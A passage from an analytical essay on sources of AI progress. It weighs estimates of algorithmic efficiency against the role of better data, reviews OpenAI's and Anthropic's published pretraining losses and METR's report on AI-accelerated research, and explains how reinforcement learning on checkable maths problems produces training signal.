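The highest of the main estimates is of a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match a given capability falls once some model has reached it. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, compared models from 2023 to 2025 using a combined score on ten tests. For each level of the score, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median rate of decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

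The trend lines are often fitted to a handful of models, and some of the results are absurd. One line implies that the compute required to reach a certain capability level fell 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, required compute would fall by a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million.

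A commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produced most of the result. The commenter argued that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. Scher reran the analysis without them. The average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. The commenter conceded the point about the main result but noted that removing two models had changed the average a lot.

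Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned newer models more closely to the tests. Reasoning models also use much more compute to answer a question, which a count of training compute does not include. After allowing for other evidence, Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Catch-up rates also overstate progress at the frontier, because only developers who are behind can train on the output of a stronger model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute.

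One of Scher's own checks shows that an estimate of algorithmic progress can include changes in training data. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, which came out about seven and a half months earlier, and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. This counts as algorithmic progress, but Alibaba also trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, and some of the text was synthetic. The newer model needed less compute despite the extra text because it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

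| Estimate | Models | Measure | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231, from 2012 to 2023 | Loss on fixed text | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179, up to 2025 | 38 tests | About 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | 809, from 2022 to 2025 | MMLU-Pro | About 3.5-fold | |
| Scher | Released 2023 to 2025 | Ten tests | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
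| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | | Published estimates, including Ho's own two and Scher's | About 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Some of the ranges are 95% intervals, others are 80% intervals around a personal guess, and the one for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* spans three model families. Even so, several methods give similar results, with the compute needed falling a few-fold each year, and Ho thinks the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

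### Removing innovations one by one

Ho's first study implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that total by measuring individual improvements. They trained small models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

The components were the activation function, which transforms values inside each layer; the method of encoding each token's position in the passage; normalization, which keeps internal values in a workable range; the learning-rate schedule; and the optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters. The schedule made almost no difference. Normalization and the optimizer mattered most, and each saved less than a factor of two.

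They also replaced the whole design. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which process a passage one token at a time. Nearly all current ones are Transformers, which compare the tokens in a passage with each other directly. Together, all the changes, including this one, gave a 7.9-fold saving. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold saving, so researchers who multiply results from separate experiments will tend to overestimate the combined effect.

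Including published estimates for three improvements the team did not test brings the total to a factor of about 76. These estimates are a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only some of their parameters for each token), about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and about 3 for better data. A 290-fold gap remains.

Scale accounts for most of the gap. A Transformer's advantage over an LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023 compute budgets.

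| Change | Saving at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| From the 2020 rule for dividing compute to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Smaller changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for 81% of the 22,000-fold total, and the first two changes make up 88% of that share. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from data selection, better tokenizers, many small innovations, or error in the curves.

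The gain in the second row, one of the two biggest "algorithmic" gains, came from a decision to train on more text. The 2020 rule was to put most extra compute into larger models, whereas the Chinchilla rule was to increase the amount of text as fast as the size of the model. A developer without the text could not have made that change.

If the reconstruction is right, much of the measured progress did not require new ideas after 2018. Simply building larger Transformers would have widened their efficiency advantage over a hypothetical LSTM trained with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In their example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves in efficiency by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no improvement relative to ordinary Transformers, over which its advantage stays at twofold.

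However, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the curves extrapolate to more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest run, and a small error in either slope would change the answer a lot. There is also reason to doubt that Ho's method would count so much scaling as new ideas. His data include many Transformers trained with similar compute in different years, and if the later ones were no better, the fit should show no progress. But compute and date rise together so closely that the fit may not separate their effects.

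Gundlach and colleagues did not test any datasets, partly because small-scale results might not carry over to the larger, more mixed datasets that leading developers use. Their work narrows the range of estimates for what algorithms contributed before 2023, but estimates of what data contributed still depend on published guesses.

### The case that most of it is data

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have grown about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain this, because the two models have broadly similar designs. In Epoch AI's essay, he concludes that better data probably explains most recent progress, and that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. He credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view.

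Millidge compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, from 2025. He says Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup but performs vastly better. Even with an endless supply of Llama 2's training text, a developer would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3. He also expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's kind of data would be substantially worse on every test. Nobody released such a model, so outsiders attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to scale.

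Millidge argues that the new data works because it is close to what people want models to do. Llama 2 trained mostly on web pages that happened to include some mathematics and code, while Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 probably still retains more information from obscure forum posts from 2008, but no one tests models on that material. Millidge also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, much of it apparently from leading AI developers.

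Millidge acknowledges that the argument comes from experience in the field, not detailed measurements. In the Qwen3 comparison, more than the kind of data changed. Alibaba used about 18 times as many tokens as Meta had used for Llama 2, and Qwen3 also went through much more training afterwards. The comparison is good evidence against a large role for architecture, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better text, more text or reinforcement learning.

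Patel and Han's crossed experiment provides better evidence. In it, newer data saved about three times as much compute as newer methods, though only in very small models. Writing in February 2026, Ho observes that the best models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this, whereas innovations that help only at larger scale can't. Better reinforcement learning could also explain it, and Ho's argument does not rule that out. He is not convinced that data accounts for all the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic text still found very fast progress.

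### The case for algorithms and reinforcement learning

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) divides the remainder into finer categories. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method, excluding the Transformer, raised efficiency less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. He separately counts better data, ways of handling longer passages and adjustments to particular hardware. His last category is for changes that he thinks cannot be described as efficiency gains, including reinforcement learning and the ability to use tools.

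He tries the scheme on nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of:

- a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware
- a factor of 5 from better learning methods
- a factor of 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware
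- a factor of 8 from better data

Excluding hardware, data would account for 45% of the saving on a logarithmic scale, slightly more than any other item. These figures are guesses chosen to fit a known total. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and says he has never trained a language model.

Byrnes is also sceptical of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress runs at about fourfold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. He suspects double-counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that they do useful work less of the time, and then fixes the problem, it might record the fix as algorithmic progress and the new chips as more compute. Readers pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate and had put the 2020 rate at only 1.68-fold a year, which makes his claim less extreme.

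The more important disagreement concerns reinforcement learning. One commenter objected that it can count as an efficiency gain, because a small model trained with it can match a much larger one trained without it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although each answer then takes more computing. The commenter added that reinforcement learning had enabled models to do advanced mathematics and long programming tasks that they could not do before.

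The same commenter argued that synthetic data should count as an algorithmic gain, since developers need better algorithms to produce it. Likewise, a collection of problems with checkable answers was of limited use until developers had a training method that could exploit it. If neither the method nor the problems would have achieved much alone, there is no correct way to divide the gain between them, and either could be credited with all of it. Millidge partly agrees. He counts reinforcement learning as the main real algorithmic advance of recent years but says that it depends vitally on its datasets.

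Most of the estimates provide little evidence on this dispute, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use after pretraining. Ho's 2024 study deliberately excluded training after pretraining. The newer studies include some of its effects on test scores but little of the compute it used, so some of the efficiency gains they report may be due to uncounted compute.

### Telling more web text from better data

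A study that uses only total compute and date cannot separate the benefit of more web text, which it mostly attributes to compute, from the benefit of better text, which it mostly attributes to the remainder. Ho and colleagues (2024) could do more because their formula has a separate term for tokens. An earlier study of image classifiers, which they cite, used this approach to attribute 10–30% of progress to larger datasets.

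The formula also splits the remainder into gains per parameter and gains per token. Most of the improvement was in gains per token, as expected if text had been getting better. But Ho considers this weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result. A training method that learns more from the same text would also produce the same pattern.

Byrnes argues that better data mainly improves test scores and practical use, not loss on a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. If so, Ho's threefold figure, which is based on loss, reflects less of the progress in data than the sixfold figure from test scores. That might explain part of the gap between them, though the two figures also cover different periods and models.

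Separating the two would take at least two more variables for each model: the number of unique tokens of each kind, and a measure of quality that does not come from the model's own scores. The formula might then be:

capability = k₁ log N + k₂ log U_web + k₃ log U_other + qQ + b

U_web is the number of unique web tokens, U_other is the number of unique tokens from other sources, and Q is the quality of the data. A large k₂ would support the claim that more web text drove progress, and a large q would support the claim that better data did. Researchers could measure Q by training the same small model on a sample from each dataset and testing it, although Ardalani and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets can change with scale. The formula would also need a term for compute spent on reinforcement learning, or b would include its effect too.

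A statistical fit can separate the effects of compute, data and algorithms only if they vary independently. They do to some extent among open models, since the number of training tokens varies widely even within a year. But few developers say what data they trained on, and the closed developers with the best models publish even less.

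## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures show

The companies with the best closed models still do not publish what text they train on, but in late 2026 two of them published their models' pretraining loss. On 22 November OpenAI released figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. On 4 December Kaplan replied with figures for Anthropic's Claude models and compared both companies' losses with test scores. The exchange was about safety, because OpenAI had proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. But the figures are also relevant to the data wall, because if a shortage of text held back the strongest models, it should show up first in pretraining loss.

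### What the companies measured

OpenAI tests its models on a snapshot of its own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as fixed and kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code and GPT-4 about 0.91. In 2026 losses fell below 0.8, and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, reached 0.761. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

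Code is an awkward test for a data wall because most forecasts of a shortage are about web prose. A developer with no new prose can still lower its model's loss on code by training on more code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining is still improving, and gives adjusting the share of code in the training data as an example of the dull work that may produce further gains.

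Anthropic's losses fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for a model it had not released by early December. They can't be compared with OpenAI's, because developers use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft's loss for its MAI-2 model can be compared with OpenAI's because, according to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI let Microsoft report a result on the same code, with the same tokenizer. MAI-2's loss was 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

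Kaplan's capability scores are from AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale. Most of the values below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | |
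| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | |

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
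| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Late 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
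| Anthropic internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. A gap of a few points between a Claude model and a GPT model therefore means little, but comparisons between models from the same company should be fairly reliable.

### Higher scores at the same loss

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149 in under a year. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose by 10.5 points.

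The simplest explanation for such equal losses is that a company used RL to further train one pretrained model, or several nearly identical ones. If so, the flat stretch in each table may cover only one or two pretraining runs, so it isn't evidence that repeated attempts to improve pretraining failed. The scores are still strong evidence against the view that internet data drove recent gains, because additional web text can't explain a large improvement between models with the same pretraining. Part of the improvement came from using more compute for each answer, since o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they reply.

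The timing fits as well. The rate of improvement in Epoch AI's capability index rose by 90% in April 2024, after a year in which OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely changed.

In 2026, too, changes in loss have not matched changes in capability, though the mismatch has been smaller. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. Anthropic's internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

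### Orion and GPT-4.5

The belief that pretraining had stalled came in large part from reports in late 2024 that Orion had disappointed OpenAI's staff. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining might be hitting a wall, and companies turning to reasoning models instead. OpenAI released Orion the next month as GPT-4.5.

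The figures now available show that the staff had reason to be disappointed, but that pretraining hadn't stopped working. GPT-4.5 (Orion) had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, roughly a third of the drop of about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Its capability score was 10 points above GPT-4o's but 5.5 below that of o1, which OpenAI had already released.

The figures don't show why the improvement was small. Training a much larger model on the same text would produce a similar result, since only the model-size term of the scaling law shrinks. So would technical problems with the larger model or a poor training setup. However, OpenAI reached 0.761 within two years, while the internet changed little. If a lack of data did hold Orion back, OpenAI later found better data or a way to manage without it.

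GPT-4.5 and RL also needed the same money and chips. OpenAI could get 15.5 points by using RL to turn GPT-4o into o1, or 10 points by training GPT-4.5, a larger and more expensive model. A company facing that choice would put most of its effort into RL even if it had unlimited text.

### Why loss stood still

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. From 2022 to early 2026, pretraining loss fell by only about 0.022 a year. thezvi notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from steps after pretraining. A shortage of text is only one of several possible reasons for the slow decline in loss.

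Part of the flat line could be an artefact of the tokenizer. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Loss is an average per token, so an equally good model has a higher loss if its tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.904 × 0.95 = 0.859 on the old scale, an improvement of about 0.05 over GPT-4 that the chart doesn't show. This could account for the flat line between those two models, but not for the flat years that followed, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

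The philosopher Toby Ord has a broader worry that the whole shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of text. But all the models predicted the same text, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would shift every figure by much the same amount and leave the differences largely unchanged. It would be a more serious problem if recent training data resembled OpenAI's code more closely than older data did. Microsoft's result makes it somewhat less likely that the curve's shape is peculiar to OpenAI's data, although Microsoft has unusually close access to OpenAI's work.

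OpenAI may also have used its progress to make models cheaper. A company with hundreds of millions of users saves a lot of money by serving a smaller model, and if better methods let that model match the old one's loss, the chart shows no progress. This likely explains GPT-4o, which OpenAI sold as a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published either model's size.

A smaller model needs more data to reach the same loss, however. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 45 trillion training tokens to match the loss of a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. So if OpenAI did shrink its models at constant loss, it must have found more text, better text or better methods during the years when its loss seemed stuck.

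A lack of chips is better documented. Josh You estimates that another generational jump would have tied up a large share of OpenAI's chips in early 2025. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) goes further, calling it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. This explanation doesn't require a shortage of text, and it correctly predicts that the loss would fall once OpenAI had more chips and had fixed its technical problems.

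A shortage of data explains the flat years less well. Anthropic draws on the same web, and its loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and June 2024, while OpenAI's went from about 0.91 to 0.904. A shortage common to the whole industry should have slowed both companies. However, Anthropic started from a less capable model and had more room to catch up before any limit mattered, which weakens the comparison. Later events are the best argument against a shortage of text as the main cause.

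### The steep fall in 2026

In METR's fit, OpenAI's loss began falling by about 0.156 a year in February 2026, about seven times the earlier rate. METR excluded OpenAI's unreleased model, whose loss was 0.732, from the calculation. 机器之心 reports a range of 4 to 10 times, which better reflects the uncertainty of an estimate based on so few models.

A limited stock of web text could not have caused this, because the stock did not suddenly grow in 2026. OpenAI also had not hit a floor set by the text it already had, since its models' loss fell far below the level where it had been stuck. The fall therefore rules out a data wall at OpenAI's 2024 level of loss, though OpenAI may still have faced a shortage that it overcame by using other data.

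In a footnote to its post, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and less to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The footnote doesn't mention data, but "research" could easily include data work, such as better filters, synthetic code or records of programmers using tools. 机器之心 says pretraining loss reflects a company's data engineering as well as its model designs and algorithms, and outside estimates of algorithmic progress normally include better data too.

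Raising compute is unlikely to have been enough. OpenAI has not published the training compute of its models, but suppose GPT-4 took 20 times as much as GPT-3.5, which is probably a low guess. If a 20-fold increase lowers the loss by 0.08, then going from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take an increase of

20^(0.141/0.08) ≈ 200-fold

At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year for the largest training runs, that would take more than three years. The true requirement would be higher, because part of the gain between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 must have come from better methods and each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Much of the 2026 fall must therefore have come from better methods or better data. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. Such a chart would show how much each model had gained beyond what its compute would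 explain, but it couldn't separate the effect of methods from that of data.

gw's explanation for the sudden timing is that several things arrived together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That was just when the curve bends. Between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra there were perhaps five or six months, enough for one or more further large runs, since outsiders usually put the length of such a run at three to four months. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and then used chips that it had not been able to put to good use before. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

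If gw is right, the rapid fall will slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. It would also slow if the gains came from adding a large, previously unused source of code. OpenAI expects the opposite, and thinks 2027 could bring a great many advances in pretraining as AI takes over more of the research. It has some reason to think so, because after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, that model began solving mathematics problems that researchers had long been unable to solve.

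OpenAI's loss has been falling seven times as fast as before, but capability on broad tests has not sped up nearly as much, as METR also pointed out. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added 50 points, but the gain was 27, even with another year and a half of improvements in RL. One possible reason is that OpenAI's recent models have improved more at predicting code than at other things. Another is that points may be harder to gain near the top of the index.

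### Anthropic's steadier curve

The pattern of flat years followed by a steep fall fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. The published values only weakly support 机器之心's claim that Anthropic's curve also became noticeably steeper in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by roughly 0.025 a year from then to Fable 5.2. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same loss as 3.7 and came out eight months earlier. If the first period ends with 3.5 instead, the loss fell faster in the first period (0.027 a year) than in the second (less than 0.02).

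Only the internal models show a clear acceleration. Their loss fell by 0.013 between August and November 2026, a rate of about 0.05 a year. This rate is based on only three models in three months, and companies don't finish training runs at even intervals.

Anthropic's losses show little sign of either a wall or a breakthrough. Its pretraining improved at a moderate pace over more than three years, except from June 2024 to February 2025, when the loss stayed flat, probably because Anthropic chose to build on the same pretrained model. Its capability scores rose more than OpenAI's for the same reduction in loss. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, the score rose by 39 points while the loss fell by 0.042. Either RL and other later training must have produced much of that gain, or the same reduction in loss must correspond to a larger capability gain when measured on Anthropic's test text.

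### How much text fits into 10^26 operations

Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The companies don't publish token counts, but this limit allows a rough estimate of how much text the models could have used.

With r training tokens per parameter in place of the Chinchilla ratio of 20, the earlier formula for the number of tokens becomes:

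D = √(rC/6)

| Tokens per parameter | Most tokens in 10^26 operations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion | 910 billion |
| 100 | 41 trillion | 410 billion |
| 400 | 82 trillion | 200 billion |
| 1,000 | 129 trillion | 129 billion |
| 5,400 | 300 trillion | 56 billion |

At 20 to 100 tokens per parameter, the range that most discussions of large models assume, a run could use at most 18 to 41 trillion tokens. That is 6% to 14% of Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion. Without the allowance for repetition, the stock is 60 to 150 trillion tokens, and that maximum is between an eighth and two-thirds of it. Open developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have disclosed similar totals, so Anthropic probably trained on a similar amount.

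But Anthropic's models may be sparse, using only some of their parameters for each token. For a sparse model, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, and training often uses far more than 100 tokens for each one. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, a ratio of 400. At that ratio, 10^26 operations would cover 82 trillion tokens, more than the lower estimate of the unique usable text on the indexed web. Sparse designs therefore weaken the limit a lot. Using the full 300 trillion tokens would still require a model with no more than 56 billion active parameters, which is possible but small for a company's best model.

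Accounting for RL lowers the estimate. If Anthropic's figure covers all training and half the compute went to RL, the first two limits would fall to about 13 trillion and 29 trillion tokens. Kaplan also said some models took far less than 10^26 operations. At 10^25, the limits would be 6 trillion and 13 trillion tokens.

The totals count every token a model processes, including repeated and synthetic ones, so the amount of unique human text could be much smaller. However, the compute needed to write the synthetic text would not be counted as part of the training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A company could spend more on producing its training data than on training the final model.

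Anthropic's loss kept falling while its runs stayed modest, so it was getting more out of each operation. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for this but does not say how much of that progress was better data. The falling loss counts against the idea that Anthropic had run out of good text. The modest runs do not show that it has plenty left, because a developer that has run out also has little reason to make its runs bigger.

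Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on its own research. If he is right, the text a run needs would level off at the figures in the table. Epoch AI's estimate that one run will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 assumes that datasets keep growing, so it might never come true.

This applies to Anthropic more than to its rivals. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news article on McCandlish's remarks, reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other companies, though it can't see their figures. OpenAI cites compute investment as one of the main reasons for its progress in 2026, which suggests that its training runs grew. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, because it has been urging governments not to regulate by a threshold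 of 10^26 operations alone and would like the threshold lowered to 10^25.

### METR's report on Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They had access to internal figures on pretraining, RL, the compute used for each, and test results for unreleased models. Their main finding was that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.

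Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of this acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research and development. That would leave about 20% for everything else, including growth in training compute. On METR's figures, then, growth in compute can't be the main explanation, which agrees with what Kaplan said about modest training runs. But AI research assistants also write synthetic data, filter web pages and build tasks for RL, so some of the acceleration METR attributes to AI may have come from better data.

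METR observed no bottleneck and no sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. A shortage of data would be one such bottleneck, so this is evidence against a data wall. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether text, chips or anything else had come close to limiting progress.

Anthropic's redactions go beyond that one analysis. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. In the German version of the report, republished by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. METR is a credible organisation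 with unusual access, so its conclusion deserves weight, although that conclusion is closer to expert testimony than to a published measurement.

Another possible explanation for the doubling is large-scale RL. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a twofold acceleration in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such jump that year. Their acceleration came in late 2025 and was about the same size, so it may be the same effect of large-scale RL, arriving a year or so later. If two separate causes had each doubled the pace, the frontier as a whole should have sped up fourfold, and it has not.

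Anthropic's published loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 by April 2026, so the company had improved its pretraining and RL was not the only thing that changed. But the series includes no models between those dates, so it is unclear whether pretraining improved before or after the acceleration in late 2025.

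## Returns to reinforcement learning tasks and expert data

Much of the recent improvement that did not come from web text came from reinforcement learning (RL), which needs its own training data. Developers may run short of RL tasks too if these have the same diminishing returns as web pages, but RL gets far more out of each example because a model can attempt the same problem many times.

### From a problem to a training signal

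The simplest RL tasks are ones a program can check, such as a maths question with a known answer or a coding task with a set of tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup. At each training step, a model with 8 billion parameters receives 48 maths problems and writes 16 solutions to each. It chooses tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ. A program then gives each solution a reward, r, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the basic version of the method, the training signal for a solution is its advantage:

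advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the 16 solutions to the same problem. Training makes the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in solutions with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 will contain no right solution.

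A problem is useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. As the model improves, easy problems stop helping and some that were too hard start to help. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they permanently dropped every problem the model solved at least 90% of the time.

One short question can produce a lot of training text. Sixteen solutions of up to 14,000 tokens each can come to more than 200,000 tokens, and the next pass over the same question produces different solutions. But checking whether a solution is right or wrong adds at most one bit of information, however long the solution is, whereas in pretraining the text supplies the correct next token at every position.

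### How few problems are enough

In the most extreme test, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, 2025). Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%.

| Distinct training problems | Average on six maths tests |
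|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| 1 | 35.7% |
| 2 | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 35.9% |
| 7,500 | 36.7% |

One of the problems that worked asks how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually do every step except the last, a cube root, and it still answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. That is correct to one decimal place, although the dataset gives 12.8. Learning to solve this problem can hardly have taught the model much mathematics.

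The model must already have had most of the ability the tests measured. Its developers had collected up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text, according to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay that traces models' strengths and weaknesses to their training data. Wang and colleagues also found that rewarding varied output, without checking any answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. They attribute much of the gain from training on some single problems, and on the full set, to correcting the format of the model's answers. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one specially written problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, but the model may already have had that ability too.

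A less extreme experiment gives a better idea of how much developers can reuse a normal set of problems. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) held the total amount of training fixed and varied how many times the model used each problem. Using each problem 25 times worked about as well as using all-new problems, but at 100 times the model overfitted. Repeated web text loses its value much sooner, because the model sees exactly the same words each time.

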